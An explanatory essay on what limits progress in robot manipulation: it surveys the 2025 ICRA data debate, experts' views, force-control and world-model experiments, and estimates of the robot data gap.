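A VLA still needs examples of movement, and the It Can Think essay gives more credit for the recent boom to two projects that made those examples cheap to record. ALOHA is a set of inexpensive arms for teleoperation. A mobile kit with four arms costs a bit over $30,000, about what a single research arm cost when the essay's author was a graduate student. With UMI, people record examples by doing the task with a hand-held gripper instead of a robot, so they can collect them in many homes and workplaces.

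Cheaper hardware therefore helped relieve the shortage of data, much as tougher motors had made reinforcement learning more useful for walking. The essay's author predicts that data will eventually solve robotics but doesn't expect human demonstrations to be enough, because operators can record only so much. Robots will eventually have to collect their own data, and developers will need good algorithms to select the useful parts.

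### The ICRA debate of May 2025

By 2025 the case for data was prominent enough that the ICRA conference in Atlanta ended with a debate titled "Data will solve robotics and automation: True or false?" Ken Goldberg moderated, and Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published an account of the debate in Science Robotics, titled *Data will solve robotics and automation*. In *Will Data Solve Robotics?*, Grassmann (2025) reports that the six speakers first defended assigned positions, three on each side, and gradually moved to their own opinions, which were closer together.

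Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech, Daniela Rus of MIT and Tedrake argued for data. Garg said that roboticists had long worked in separate communities with separate methods, and that data was giving them a common foundation. He thought that experiments had to come before theory for complex tasks. Rus argued that physical models describe controlled settings well but that their assumptions fail elsewhere, and that nobody can derive laundry folding from first principles. She also considered transformers, the type of network behind most language models, unsuitable for robots, so her case for data included a demand for different algorithms.

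Tedrake relied on demonstrations. His team had trained a two-armed robot with simple grippers to core and slice apples that differed in size, shape and firmness. As the training data covered more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers used to program by hand.

On the other side, Aude Billard of EPFL in Switzerland said that real-world data is scarce, simulations are limited and physical tasks vary endlessly. She considered collecting ever more data wasteful, because an additional recording helps only if it contains new information. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT described intelligence as a combination of data and priors, the assumptions engineers build in before training, and asked how much of each a robot needs. Frank Park of Seoul National University objected to the energy and tedious human labor that large models require. He added that a system can handle more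 than 99% of situations and still fail catastrophically in the rest, as self-driving cars have shown.

The speakers disagreed less about the present bottleneck than the title suggests. Billard argued that data won't be the solution because it is scarce, but its scarcity is also a reason to think robots lack data most. The main disagreement was over how much knowledge of physics engineers should build in. A question from the audience about synthetic data showed that the line between data and built-in knowledge is blurred, since simulated examples count as data but come from a physical model that someone had to write.

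Neither MIT CSAIL nor Grassmann reports a vote. Wang, who was there and favored "false", wrote that most of the audience leaned the same way but gave no numbers. Even an exact count would be weak evidence, because speakers can win people over while arguing against their own beliefs. *The future of robotics research*, by Wang, Tang and colleagues, reports that some did so at ICRA debates in 2019 and 2020, which polled the audience before and after.

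Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* reports that at a later debate at a conference in China, 80% of about 3,000 attendees doubted beforehand that humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050, and 90% doubted it afterward. The vote was on a different question, and Goldberg attributed the shift mainly to an argument about the history of unemployment, so the results are weak evidence of what roboticists think is holding robots back.

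### Disagreement in 2026

The table below covers three groups. Agrawal, Kuindersma, Parada, Tedrake and Park spoke to Quanta Magazine. MIT Technology Review quoted Hurst and LeCun in October, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Humanoid Robot Hype Outpaces Lab Reality* (2026). Wang Xiaogang and Yao spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July. Companies there felt short of both data and a good "brain", according to Chen's *China's robot firms' lament* (2026).

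| Speaker | Work | View of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Pulkit Agrawal | Studies robot learning and force control at MIT | Robots have to master force and inertia |
| Scott Kuindersma | Formerly at Boston Dynamics | Useful humanoids must control force as well as position |
| Carolina Parada | Leads robotics at Google DeepMind, which develops VLAs | Learning positions goes surprisingly far, but even an internet-sized supply of such data would probably not be enough |
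| Russ Tedrake | Trains large behavior models, which resemble VLAs | The hardware is exceptional; robots need large-scale data and large pre-trained models |
| Frank Park | Wrote the textbook *Modern Robotics* | The VLA architecture is wrong, and networks should learn the basics of physics |
| Jonathan Hurst | Agility Robotics | The premise that more data is the answer is fundamentally flawed |
| Yann LeCun | AI pioneer and supporter of world models | Methods that worked for language do not work for robots |
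| Wang Xiaogang | Chairs Ace Robotics | Companies must improve hardware, data and models together, and too few robots are at work |
| Yao Maoqing | Senior vice-president at the humanoid maker AgiBot | There is far too little data about the physical world to train world models |

These views overlap more than their wording suggests. Most of the people Quanta Magazine interviewed expected progress to come from new hardware and software together. They thought touch sensors and stronger, lighter, more flexible hands would help a great deal, but none thought a breakthrough in materials, such as artificial muscles, was necessary. Tedrake was the most dismissive of complaints about hardware, because a person can already do a lot with today's robots by remote control.

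The sharpest disagreement is over whether current models will generalize if they get more data, and the same result can support either side. Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.7 model had nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had not trained on. The company later found small amounts of relevant material in the training data. Supporters of data could argue that the model learned a lot from a few examples, while critics could argue that it still depended on having seen something similar and didn't quite finish the task.

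China's experience is useful because its companies have plenty of robot bodies. They made nearly 90% of the roughly 15,000 humanoids shipped in 2025, according to Newsroom America. The Straits Times' *Humanoids have bodies. They still need brains* (2026) describes hundreds of humanoids boxing, making lattes and doing laundry at the Shanghai conference, but its headline matches the companies' own complaints. So the number of robots doesn't seem to be the main limit, though their quality might be, since a factory can make thousands of humanoids with mediocre hands.

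Wang Xiaogang's complaint about deployment points to a circular problem. Robots at work would generate the data developers want, but customers have little use for robots that can't yet do the work. Some companies get around this by having people operate the robots. The Chinese firm UBTECH sent more than 1,000 humanoids to factories in 2025, and Briefly's *Humanoid robots step up their game* reports that people still have to control the robots like puppets for many activities, which also produces training data.

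### Do roboticists blame what they work on?

Many of these diagnoses match the speaker's job. Kim designs actuators and credits them for robots' ability to walk, Agrawal studies force control and thinks robots must master force, and a roboticist who wrote a textbook on the mathematics of robots wants more physics in the networks. Companies show the same pattern. Devanthro, which develops a remotely operated robot, followed the 2025 debate and concluded in *Alona on Stage at ICRA 2025 in Atlanta* that data drives progress and algorithms are secondary for now. Wang thought most of the audience had leaned the other way.

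People also choose their work according to what they think matters, so this pattern doesn't prove bias. Tedrake made his name in the mathematics of control before he began training large models, and he seems to have changed specialty because of the evidence. He told the ICRA audience that seeing successful demonstrations "day in and day out" makes people start believing in data, and that progress might require roboticists to discard models they had spent years building. The It Can Think essay's author moved from planning methods to data for similar reasons.

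Nautilus asked Goldberg whether roboticists might share a blind spot, since their careers depend on the public taking the field seriously without overhyping it. He replied that they know the limitations because they work with the robots. That is a good reason to trust them about what robots fail at today, but a weaker one to trust them about which new method would help, because their explanations have changed so often.

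Opinions that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. The Chinese manufacturers' complaints only partly meet that test, because a company that sells robot hardware has some reason to blame the software. Zaremba's opinion meets it, since he closed his own team for lack of data while still believing in its methods. Parada's doubt that position data would be enough also meets it, because her company has invested heavily in VLAs. Zaremba and Parada could both be right if data was the most useful thing to add in the early 2020s but the recordings that companies now collect leave out something important. Kuindersma thinks videos and human demonstrations do lack many of the signals that a robot needs to control force intelligently.

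## The case that algorithms are the limit

People who blame algorithms argue mainly that robots need far more examples than people do to learn a manual skill, and that the networks companies now train learn where to move but not how hard to push. Both arguments depend on today's robot hardware being good enough for a lot of useful work. Tedrake infers that it is from what people can do with robots by remote control.

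### People as proof that faster learning is possible

Many teenagers can drive after about 10 hours of practice, and an adult can usually work out how to use an unfamiliar can opener in minutes. Google DeepMind's shoe-lacing robot needed thousands of demonstrations and still often failed. The human brain shows that a learner can be *sample-efficient*, meaning that it needs few examples, so better algorithms could in principle let robots learn each task from much less data.

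Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company SSI, made a general version of this argument in a podcast interview with Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*). He thinks the most fundamental weakness of current models is that they generalize much worse than people. Robots can become dexterous after a huge amount of simulated training, he said, but a physical robot that picks up a new skill as quickly as a person seems "very out of reach". He suspects that people learn fast partly because they can judge their own progress. A learner driver senses immediately that a turn went badly, whereas in reinforcement learning a network often gets no score until the attempt is over.

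However, the 10 hours leave out everything the driver learned earlier. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day until age five and 14 hours a day after that has about 83,000 waking hours by age 17, roughly 8,000 times the driving practice. Evolution also shaped the driver's eyes, hands and brain. Robots look less wasteful with data when this is counted. The few hours of recordings that Physical Intelligence collected for each household challenge likewise came on top of broad earlier training.

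Hours of visual experience can't fully explain why teenagers are more capable than robots. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a world model trained on more than a million hours of internet video, about 12 times as long as a 17-year-old has been awake. After further training on under 62 hours of robot video, it could control arms well enough to pick up and place objects in two unfamiliar laboratories. That is impressive for so little robot data, but far short of what a teenager can do. However, the teenager also learned by acting and touching things, so this example could also support the case that data or hardware is the limit.

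Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain much of people's skill at seeing and moving. But he argues that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and that these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people "might just have better machine learning, period."

That supports the existence of a good general learner, but it doesn't show that manual skill depends on one. Someone could learn algebra with a general method and learn to use a screwdriver mostly with inherited machinery. However, the human genome has only about three billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte, and only part of it concerns the brain. Whatever evolution passes on must therefore be compact, more like the design of a learner than a store of data, and researchers might be able to find a comparable design. Nobody knows how long that would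 take. Sutskever said he has ideas about the principle but declined to describe them. He allowed that neurons may do more computation than people think, in which case robots might also lack computing power.

### How a VLA produces a movement

The second argument is about what the networks output. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes their standard design. A pretrained vision-language model converts the camera image and the instruction into lists of numbers. A smaller network, the action expert, starts with random numbers and uses those lists to adjust them step by step until they form an *action chunk*, a short sequence of movement targets. A separate controller then drives the joints toward each target.

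Most VLAs specify the motion but leave the stiffness of the arm to the controller, as Kim, Ha and colleagues (2026) point out in *CompVLA*. The policy chooses where the hand should go, but how hard the hand pushes against an obstacle depends largely on a setting that an engineer fixed in advance. The robot may also carry out each chunk of motion without checking the contact. The main network in *FAWAM* (He, Yan and colleagues, 2026) plans only once a second, so a marker that slips off a whiteboard could stay off for most of that second unless something faster corrects it.

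### What a two-millimeter error does

The imaginary spring and shock absorber from the whiteboard example show why this matters. Roboticists call the method *impedance control* and usually write it as

F = K(x_d − x) − Dv

where F is the force, K the stiffness, x_d the target position and x the actual position. The shock absorber's term, Dv, vanishes while the marker rests against the board, which leaves K(x_d − x).

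Suppose the policy sets a target position just far enough behind the board's surface to press with 1 newton, but the camera estimate of the board's position is off by two millimeters.

| Spring | Aim behind the expected surface | Force if the board is 2 mm nearer | Force if the board is 2 mm farther |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft (100 newtons per meter) | 10 mm | 1.2 newtons | 0.8 newtons |
| Stiff (10,000 newtons per meter) | 0.1 mm | 21 newtons | None, because the marker stops short |

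The error hardly affects the soft spring, but it makes the stiff one either press with about two kilograms of force or not write at all.

A soft spring in every direction would not work either. If friction drags on the tip with 0.3 newtons, a soft spring lets the marker fall three millimeters behind its path, enough to spoil small handwriting, while the stiff one lets it fall only 0.03 millimeters behind. So the arm must be soft in some directions and stiff in others, and those directions change when it picks up a different tool.

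Recordings don't show which spring stiffness to use. When the board is exactly where the robot expects it, a stiff spring and a soft one produce the same path and the same force, so Kim and colleagues call the problem of recovering stiffness from a demonstration ill-posed. Thousands more recordings of the same kind wouldn't solve it, which makes this a better argument against simply collecting data than general complaints about inefficiency. Similarly, a policy that commands only position and orientation can't produce some combinations of position and force, so *ForceVLA2* (2026) proposes that the network command force as well.

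### Agrawal, Kuindersma and Park on force

Agrawal told Quanta Magazine that handling objects at human speed depends on controlling forces, and that machine learning has largely neglected this. Many robots get around the problem by moving slowly. He compared this to pushing a chair with a car, since a driver who goes slowly enough can control where the chair goes without thinking about force. This may partly explain why robots are so much slower than people. He also blames their stiff, heavy bodies, so he sees hardware as part of the problem, but his own research tries to fix it with software, by training humanoids in simulation to yield to contact.

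Kuindersma saw "no world" in which useful autonomous humanoids rely on position control alone, though he said it would be an overstatement to say that every useful task requires force control.

Frank Park, who wants to start again with networks that learn basic physics, went further and told the magazine that the VLA approach is "doomed to fail". In September 2026, however, he co-wrote *CompVLA*, which keeps the VLA and adds a second expert network that outputs the stiffness in each direction and how far past the surface to aim. Park may regard this as a stopgap, but the more such additions help, the less reason there is to discard the whole architecture.

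### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun's main complaint is about prediction. In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he argues that systems that manipulate language fool people into thinking they are smart. He has also said that no company building humanoids knows how to make them smart enough to be generally useful, according to The Mainstream's *Meta AI scientist warns the humanoid robot industry is entering a bubble* (2026).

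LeCun wants robots to have world models, but not ones that generate video. He argues in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* that most of what happens in the physical world is unpredictable in detail, so a network that tries to predict every pixel has to invent most of them. His alternative, JEPA, learns an abstract summary of a scene and predicts how the summary will change. Given a picture of the desired result, V-JEPA 2, a model of this kind, can compare the predicted effects of possible movements and choose one that should bring the scene closer to the picture.

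Other researchers have turned to video generators. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, uses the term *world-action models* for policies that predict future observations and movements together. A VLA's vision-language model has learned to recognize objects, but it learns about physics only from robot movements, whereas a world-action model also learns from how the scene changes. In an example from *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a VLA can follow an instruction to move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift, because it recognizes her and has already learned to move a can, but it fails to untie a shoelace if the robot data didn't include that skill.

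Jonathan Hurst rejects the idea that more data is the answer, but he may object mostly to the kind of data companies are collecting, since his own method for robot walking relies on data from simulated practice.

### The defense of position-based learning

Carolina Parada admits that vision-language-action models (VLAs) basically learn to move between defined poses. "We've been surprised ourselves at how far you can push it," she told Quanta Magazine, referring to robots with no other sensing. Physical Intelligence, for example, has succeeded at tasks involving keys and peanut butter.

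The spring formula helps explain why. If the controller is fairly soft and the camera can see the surface, the policy can press harder by aiming for a point farther behind it. A human operator does this without thinking, and imitation learning can copy the habit. Position commands therefore carry some information about force, though the policy loses control of the force when the surface isn't where it seems to be. Motors that yield on impact also make errors less damaging.

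Defenders of VLAs can also treat the lack of force as a missing input or output rather than a flaw in the whole design, which fits Parada's doubt that position data would be enough. The practical dispute is therefore mostly about whether to extend VLAs or replace them.

### Force control on the same demonstrations

If algorithms are the bottleneck, a better algorithm should greatly improve a robot's performance without any change to its hardware or training data. Google DeepMind has reported large gains from one model to the next, but no comparison that held the training data fixed, so its results can't be used to test this. Several academic experiments come closer to such a test.

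He et al. trained every base policy on the same demonstrations, 90 for each of four tasks: erasing a whiteboard, peeling a cucumber, pivoting a box and wiping a vase. They then ran 20 trials per task.

| Policy | How it uses force | Success in 80 trials |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence | Not at all | 47.5% |
| GE-Act, based on a video model | Not at all | 48.75% |
| ForceVLA | As an input | 63.75% |
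| TA-VLA | As an input, with force prediction during training | 63.75% |
| FAWAM's base policy | As an input, with prediction of future forces | 73.75% |
| Full FAWAM | Also corrects movements when the measured force differs from the prediction | 85% |

Replacing the VLA with a video-based policy produced only one more success in 80 trials, which could easily be chance. Adding force readings to the video-based policy produced 20 more. The full system also had 20 extra recordings per task of people correcting its mistakes, but the same number of corrections raised GE-Act's score by only five points without force readings.

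This is good evidence that force matters, but the force-aware policies relied on a sensor added at the robot's wrist, so the result could also support the case that hardware is the limit. The same is true of *ManipForce* (2025), which reports 83% success with force readings and 22% with cameras alone.

*CompVLA* avoids that problem because it uses force readings to label the training data but doesn't need them when the robot is working. Across three contact-rich tasks, it succeeded 67.1% of the time, 12.7 percentage points more than the best competing policy, even though some competitors had force or torque readings at run time. The robot stayed the same, but the recordings were richer than those most companies collect. Ordinary recordings of camera images and joint positions lack the force readings used to make the labels.

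How a policy represents force also matters. Earlier force-aware policies tended to reproduce the force levels in their demonstrations, so they failed when a load needed more force. *Force2Act* (2026) plans force relative to the robot's current measurement, so the planned force grows with the load. It reports 93.8% success, compared with 77.0% for the strongest alternative. A second component, which adjusts the force between plans, cut failures at pivoting a block from 30 to 10 in 150 trials.

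### World models on the same data

World-action models need no new sensor, so they offer a fairer test of algorithms. DreamZero, a world-action model from Ye and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA, made more than twice as much progress on new tasks and in new environments as leading VLAs. But the pretrained VLAs it was compared with had their own training histories, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference.

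*What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports a substantial gain from an algorithmic choice alone. It compares two versions of a model with the same data and the same pretrained video network. Both learned to predict video during training, but only one could use the network's representation of the future to choose movements while the robot was working. On familiar simulated tasks the two were nearly equal, at 97.8% and 96.9%. When the researchers changed conditions such as the camera angle, lighting and layout, the version that could use this representation scored 67.7% and the other 53.8%.

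In the same study, Zhou and colleagues showed their improved model, Simple-WAM, videos of a task it had never practiced, without any record of the robot's commands. Success on a physical robot rose from 2.2% to 87.8%. A standard VLA can't learn from such videos because they contain no commands to copy. The result doesn't show that the robot could learn a wholly new skill by watching, because the task was to store objects in a stated order, and it had already practiced storing blocks and moving objects in order. The model also received new data, but a better algorithm made these cheap recordings useful, which would matter a lot if recordings with commands remain scarce.

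The experiments only partly support LeCun's preference for abstract prediction. Simple-WAM gets nearly all its benefit from a single pass through the video network, before any clear picture of the future exists, so detailed images seem unnecessary at run time. But that network first learned by generating video. Ma and colleagues compared several kinds of prediction target and found that features describing an image's content helped in all four designs they tried. Features from a newer V-JEPA model gave one design its largest gain in altered conditions but made another worse than having no world model.

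Ma and colleagues' results also suggest that the advantage of adding a world model shrinks when a policy has more robot experience. For policies that started from a vision-language model with no robot pretraining, the four ways of adding a world model raised average success on physical robots from 45.0% to between 56.3% and 73.8%, with the same demonstrations. When they added the same designs to π0.5, which had already been trained on a large amount of robot data, average success in simulation changed by between −5.5 and +3.3 points.

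In randomized scenes, π0.5 without a world model succeeded 46.4% of the time, while the best world-model policy without robot pretraining succeeded 14.8% of the time. The two differ in more than their training data, so the gap isn't an exact measure of the value of data. But it is much larger than any improvement from world models in those scenes. The gap is consistent with the possibility that better prediction partly substitutes for robot data. If so, better prediction would help least where companies have already collected the most data.

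## The case that data is the limit

People who blame data think robot training methods already work and mainly lack examples. Some robots have shown useful behavior that nobody set out to teach. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Patel about one case in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. A laundry robot accidentally picked up two T-shirts, started folding one, and threw the other back in the bin when it got in the way. It did the same with other things the researchers dropped on the table. Levine thinks a model trained on enough varied behavior learns to combine pieces of it in new ways.

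The history of AI also supports this view. Image recognition and language both improved dramatically once researchers trained general-purpose networks on huge datasets. Ken Goldberg, who moderated the 2025 ICRA debate, accepts that the same trend will eventually produce general-purpose robots but questions how soon (Goldberg, 2025, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*).

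Computing power doesn't seem to be holding robots back. Epoch AI found that the largest manipulation models typically train with about 1% of the computing power used for leading models in other fields. The electronics company Xiaomi (2026) mainly blames a shortage of good data for keeping robot policies small.

### Why text was ready to use and movement was not

Language models learn by predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Text written for other purposes supplies both the context and the correct next token, and a single passage yields many examples. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an estimate that the world had about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text in 2024, roughly a thousand times as much as the early language model GPT-3 trained on.

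A training example for a robot has to pair what the robot sensed with what it did next. A cooking website explains how to chop an onion but doesn't record the cook's view of the knife or the angle of each finger joint. Robot actions also vary more than text. English speakers typically use about 20,000 words, arranged in a single line, Goldberg told 80,000 Hours. A robot hand needs three numbers for its position and three for its orientation, all of which change continuously, plus more for its fingers.

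### What each kind of recording leaves out

Teleoperation produces the closest match, because it records the robot's own movements, but it is expensive. A startup selling an alternative puts a robot set-up at over $40,000, plus the operator's wages, in its pitch on the website of the investor Y Combinator. Potter adds that only a fraction of the recordings are useful. Operators often can't feel what the robot touches, so they work slowly, and the RAI Institute, a robotics research organization, points out that the policy then copies their pace. That may be one reason robots take so much longer than people.

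Handheld devices can speed up data collection. TechHQ's *GoPro-equipped robot gloves teach robots new tricks* reports that people collect examples about three times faster with the UMI gripper than by teleoperation. Force sensors can make the recordings more useful. When someone loosens a stuck bolt, the turning force builds up while nothing visibly moves, so a policy trained only on images might place the wrench correctly but never pull hard enough. However, a simple gripper limits the person as well as the robot. Even practiced operators at the RAI Institute struggled to turn a screwdriver with one.

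Video from a head-mounted camera is cheaper to collect and lets people use their own hands. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes a startup that has gig workers film themselves doing physical work. *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites an industry expert's estimate that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan ($14) to capture but 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training. The video doesn't record forces, the hand often hides the object, and someone has to translate human hand movements to a robot hand with fewer joints.

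Ordinary online video is even more plentiful. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of footage, but he doesn't expect researchers to recover precise three-dimensional movements from flat images in the foreseeable future. A Carnegie Mellon team has since built a system that turns such videos into training data for robot hands, according to CMU Robotics Institute's *VideoManip Converts Videos of People and Objects Interacting Into Training Data*. The system weakens his objection, but video still doesn't show how hard a person squeezes an object.

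Robots at work produce data on real commands in real conditions, and customers pay for the hours. But most industrial robots repeat one motion, and their owners save little of the data. Nobody can yet build the robots that would produce varied enough data. Simulators can also supply examples, though so far mainly for walking.

### Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg compares the two kinds of data by converting both to time, an idea he got from Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. He explains the sum in a podcast, A3's *Ken Goldberg* (2025). If a person reads a book in two hours, reading everything used to train a large vision-language model would take about 1.2 billion hours. Physical Intelligence had recorded 10,000 hours of teleoperation:

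1,200,000,000 hours ÷ 10,000 hours = 120,000

The largest robot dataset contains about 10,000 hours, or a little over a year of continuous recording. Goldberg rounds this to one year and puts the gap between it and ChatGPT's dataset at about 100,000 years. He wrote in *Science Robotics* in August 2025 that, at the current rate of collection, a robot with a dataset the size of ChatGPT's would arrive in 100,000 years.

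The figure of 1.2 billion hours of reading is plausible. *The Scale of Robot Training* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026) takes 300 words a minute as a decent reading speed for an adult. At that speed, and with three words to every four tokens, 1.2 billion hours covers about 29 trillion tokens. Potter says the biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens.

The extrapolation is much weaker, because collection has not stayed at a year of data per year. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that the largest datasets in robotics research held a few tens of hours around 2023, until 21 institutions pooled about 2,000 hours in Open X-Embodiment. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* reports that the company Generalist had over 500,000 hours by April 2026. In November, NVIDIA released 100,000 hours of human demonstrations from a private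 collection of a million hours (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*).

| Dataset | Hours | Years of continuous recording | How many times larger 100,000 years is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment, 2023 | 2,000 | 0.2 | 440,000 |
| Physical Intelligence, 2024 | 10,000 | 1.1 | 88,000 |
| Generalist, November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 | 3,200 |
| Generalist, April 2026 | 500,000 | 57 | 1,750 |
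| NVIDIA, November 2026 | 1,000,000 | 114 | 880 |

Language models' datasets have grown too, but more slowly. Willison (2026) reports that Inkling, a model released in July, trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. If it were all text, reading it would take about 214,000 years, or 3,750 times Generalist's 57 years.

Goldberg told A3 that it won't take 100,000 years and that he gave the figure to put the problem in perspective. Still, money alone is unlikely to close the gap soon. At EconoTimes' prices, 1.2 billion hours of prepared human video would cost $100 billion to $140 billion. Venture investors put nearly $12 billion into humanoid companies in the first 11 months of 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*). The price could fall, since most of it pays for preparing the video and Xiaomi already uses an AI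 model to label its recordings.

### Is an hour of movement worth an hour of reading?

Levine told Patel that the raw size of robot data is misleading because a robot's camera takes many nearly identical pictures as an arm crosses a table. An hour of reading, by contrast, covers 18,000 words, few of which are predictable from the one before. Levine preferred to compare robot data with the datasets for training models on images and text together. He estimated the shortfall at a factor of 10 to 100, compared with 100,000 by Goldberg's method.

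It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* estimates how long robots would take to collect 2 trillion useful tokens, as many as the language model Llama 2 trained on. If a robot records ten frames a second and each frame contains one token's worth of useful information, this would take about 6,300 years of continuous recording. The essay raises the figure to 70,000 robot-years to allow for time when the robot isn't doing anything useful. It then divides the work among 1,000 robots and assumes that simulated data and human video each reduce the remaining time tenfold, which brings the total to 0.7 years at a cost of roughly a billion dollars.

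Small changes to the assumptions produce very different answers. Each camera frame takes up hundreds of tokens. If 200 of them were useful instead of one, 32 years of recording would be enough, and Generalist already has more than that. On the other hand, a target of 45 trillion tokens would lengthen the 0.7 years to about 16. The essay also acknowledges that the savings from simulation and video might not multiply. If the hardest thing to learn is how a gripper and an object press on each other, the missing data may have to come from robots. The calculation is therefore better evidence that the gap might be closable than of how long closing it would take.

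### Do robots need as much data as language models?

Goldberg thinks robots need more experience than language models, because movement is more complicated than text. He told The Robot Report (*Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots*, 2025) that 100,000 years is only the amount for language. Levine says it is reasonable to guess that robots need as much experience as language models, but that nobody knows.

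Robots might need less data than language models, partly because a vision-language-action model (VLA) can recognize a mug before it sees any robot data. Learning a language also doesn't require as many words as language models use. A child hears only 25 to 50 million words by age five, according to Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024), and can hold a conversation.

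### Do recordings of people count as robot data?

Goldberg defines robot data as video combined with a robot's motion commands. Generalist's data comes from workers who wear pincers on their hands, and NVIDIA's demonstrations come from people whose heads and hands are tracked. Excluding these human recordings would remove most of the progress since 2024 from the table above.

That seems too strict for handheld grippers, which do record an action that a robot with the same gripper can repeat. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, introduced its own recorder with the claim that "you don't need a robot to collect robot data." But developers have still needed robots for some of their data. Xiaomi trained its model on 100,000 hours of handheld recordings, then used over 7,200 hours from its own robots in real homes, partly to fit the model to those robots' bodies. EconoTimes reports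 that EgoScale, which trained on human video, also needed matching demonstrations by people and robots.

Data collected on the robot can be a tiny share of the training data. An engineer told The Robot Report that, after training on human demonstrations, a robot with a tape-dispenser hand needed only about four minutes of robot data to dispense tape up to ten times in a row. However, each attempt took about a second, so this is weak evidence about longer tasks.

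Levine argues in an essay that substitutes of this kind should supplement robot data but can't replace it. One reader replied that tennis players develop most of their skill through drills before they face strong opponents. The two positions are compatible if a robot can learn most of what it needs from recordings of people and the rest from its own experience, but nobody has established how much it would have to learn from experience for a task like cooking.

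### Putting robots to work before they are general

Goldberg proposes selling robots that do one job well and collect data as they work. To make them reliable enough, he would combine learning with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering". Engineers split the problem into modules that they can test, repair or replace separately, such as one that calculates which joint angles will put the gripper in a given place. He wants these methods mainly as a way to get started, and expects learning from data to surpass them eventually.

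Goldberg's main example is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, so he has a financial interest in the idea. Ambi first trained its package-sorting robots in simulation. The robots became worth buying once they could pick up more than 90% of packages. The company saved data on every package, at first to help with maintenance, and after four years it had about 200,000 hours (22 years) of data from 100 million packages. A robot handles around 500 packages an hour and drops a few. Goldberg told A3 that a new model trained on just 1% of this data picked packages more accurately than the old one.

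So Ambi had 22 years of data when Goldberg described the largest dataset as one year. He evidently wasn't counting Ambi's data as general-purpose. In *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) says that it closes the gap only for "a practical subclass of robot skills". The main weakness of his plan is that a robot learns a lot about packages from handling a hundred million of them, but probably very little about shirts.

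Goldberg's answer is to move robots gradually into similar jobs, from warehouses to factories, then hospitals, then homes. Ambi has taken one such step, from sorting packages to stacking them. Its warehouse images helped, but the stacking robot learned its strategy through reinforcement learning in simulation, so the new skill didn't come from working robots' data alone.

Levine also wants robots to improve on the job, and he thinks the useful question is how much data they need before they can start. In September 2025 he hoped that a robot doing something people really wanted would be in use within one or two years. But in the summary of a later talk, *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, he says most robot learning systems still rely mainly on demonstrations. A working robot's data is much less valuable if the robot can't learn from its own attempts.

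### What self-driving cars show about rare cases

Goldberg's other example is Waymo, the self-driving company that began as a Google project in 2009. Its taxis collect data every day, and he has heard that they also combine learning with classical engineering. They carry passengers in several American cities, but people still guide the cars remotely when they encounter something unfamiliar.

Rare situations explain much of this delay. If a robot meets a certain awkward situation once in every 10,000 hours, Physical Intelligence's original dataset would contain it about once, and collecting 100 examples would take a million hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots working 20 hours a day would meet it about twice a day. Deployed robots therefore encounter rare situations much faster than robots in a laboratory could, but they do so in front of customers.

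The ICRA speakers drew different lessons from such cases. MIT CSAIL reports that Rus argued that recordings of real life capture rare events that hand-written models miss. Garg said that robots trained only on raw data struggled with unusual cases that a physical model could anticipate. Both can be true, since a physical model can predict that a tall stack will topple but not that a toddler will pull it over.

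Levine gives two reasons to expect robots to progress faster than self-driving cars did. The first is that computer vision was poor in 2009, and no car then could have worked out what a "slippery floor" sign implied, as language models now can. The second is that robots can often correct their mistakes and learn from them. A parent might let a child wash dishes alone but not learn to drive alone. This second reason is a good argument for laundry and tidying but a weaker one for the care of elderly people, where Goldberg's example of a mistake is tipping a tray of hot soup onto someone's lap. Robots also face a wider range of possible actions than cars, which mostly steer, accelerate and brake.

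### What automated researchers would have to wait for

If data is the limit, automated AI researchers would still have to wait for data from the physical world. Goldberg told The Robot Report that eight hours of teleoperation gives eight hours of data, however clever the person who designed the experiment. The roughly 15,000 humanoids that manufacturers shipped in 2025 would need almost seven years of continuous work to record 100,000 years of experience. More robots would shorten the wait, but someone would have to build them and find enough varied tasks for them.

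Better research could still reduce the amount of data that robots need. When Patel asked Levine why his company didn't hire 100 times as many operators, Levine replied that more of the same data would teach robots more tasks, but that he didn't yet know which data would make them fast and robust enough to be useful. Automated researchers could help work out which data that is, although they would have to test their answers on robots.

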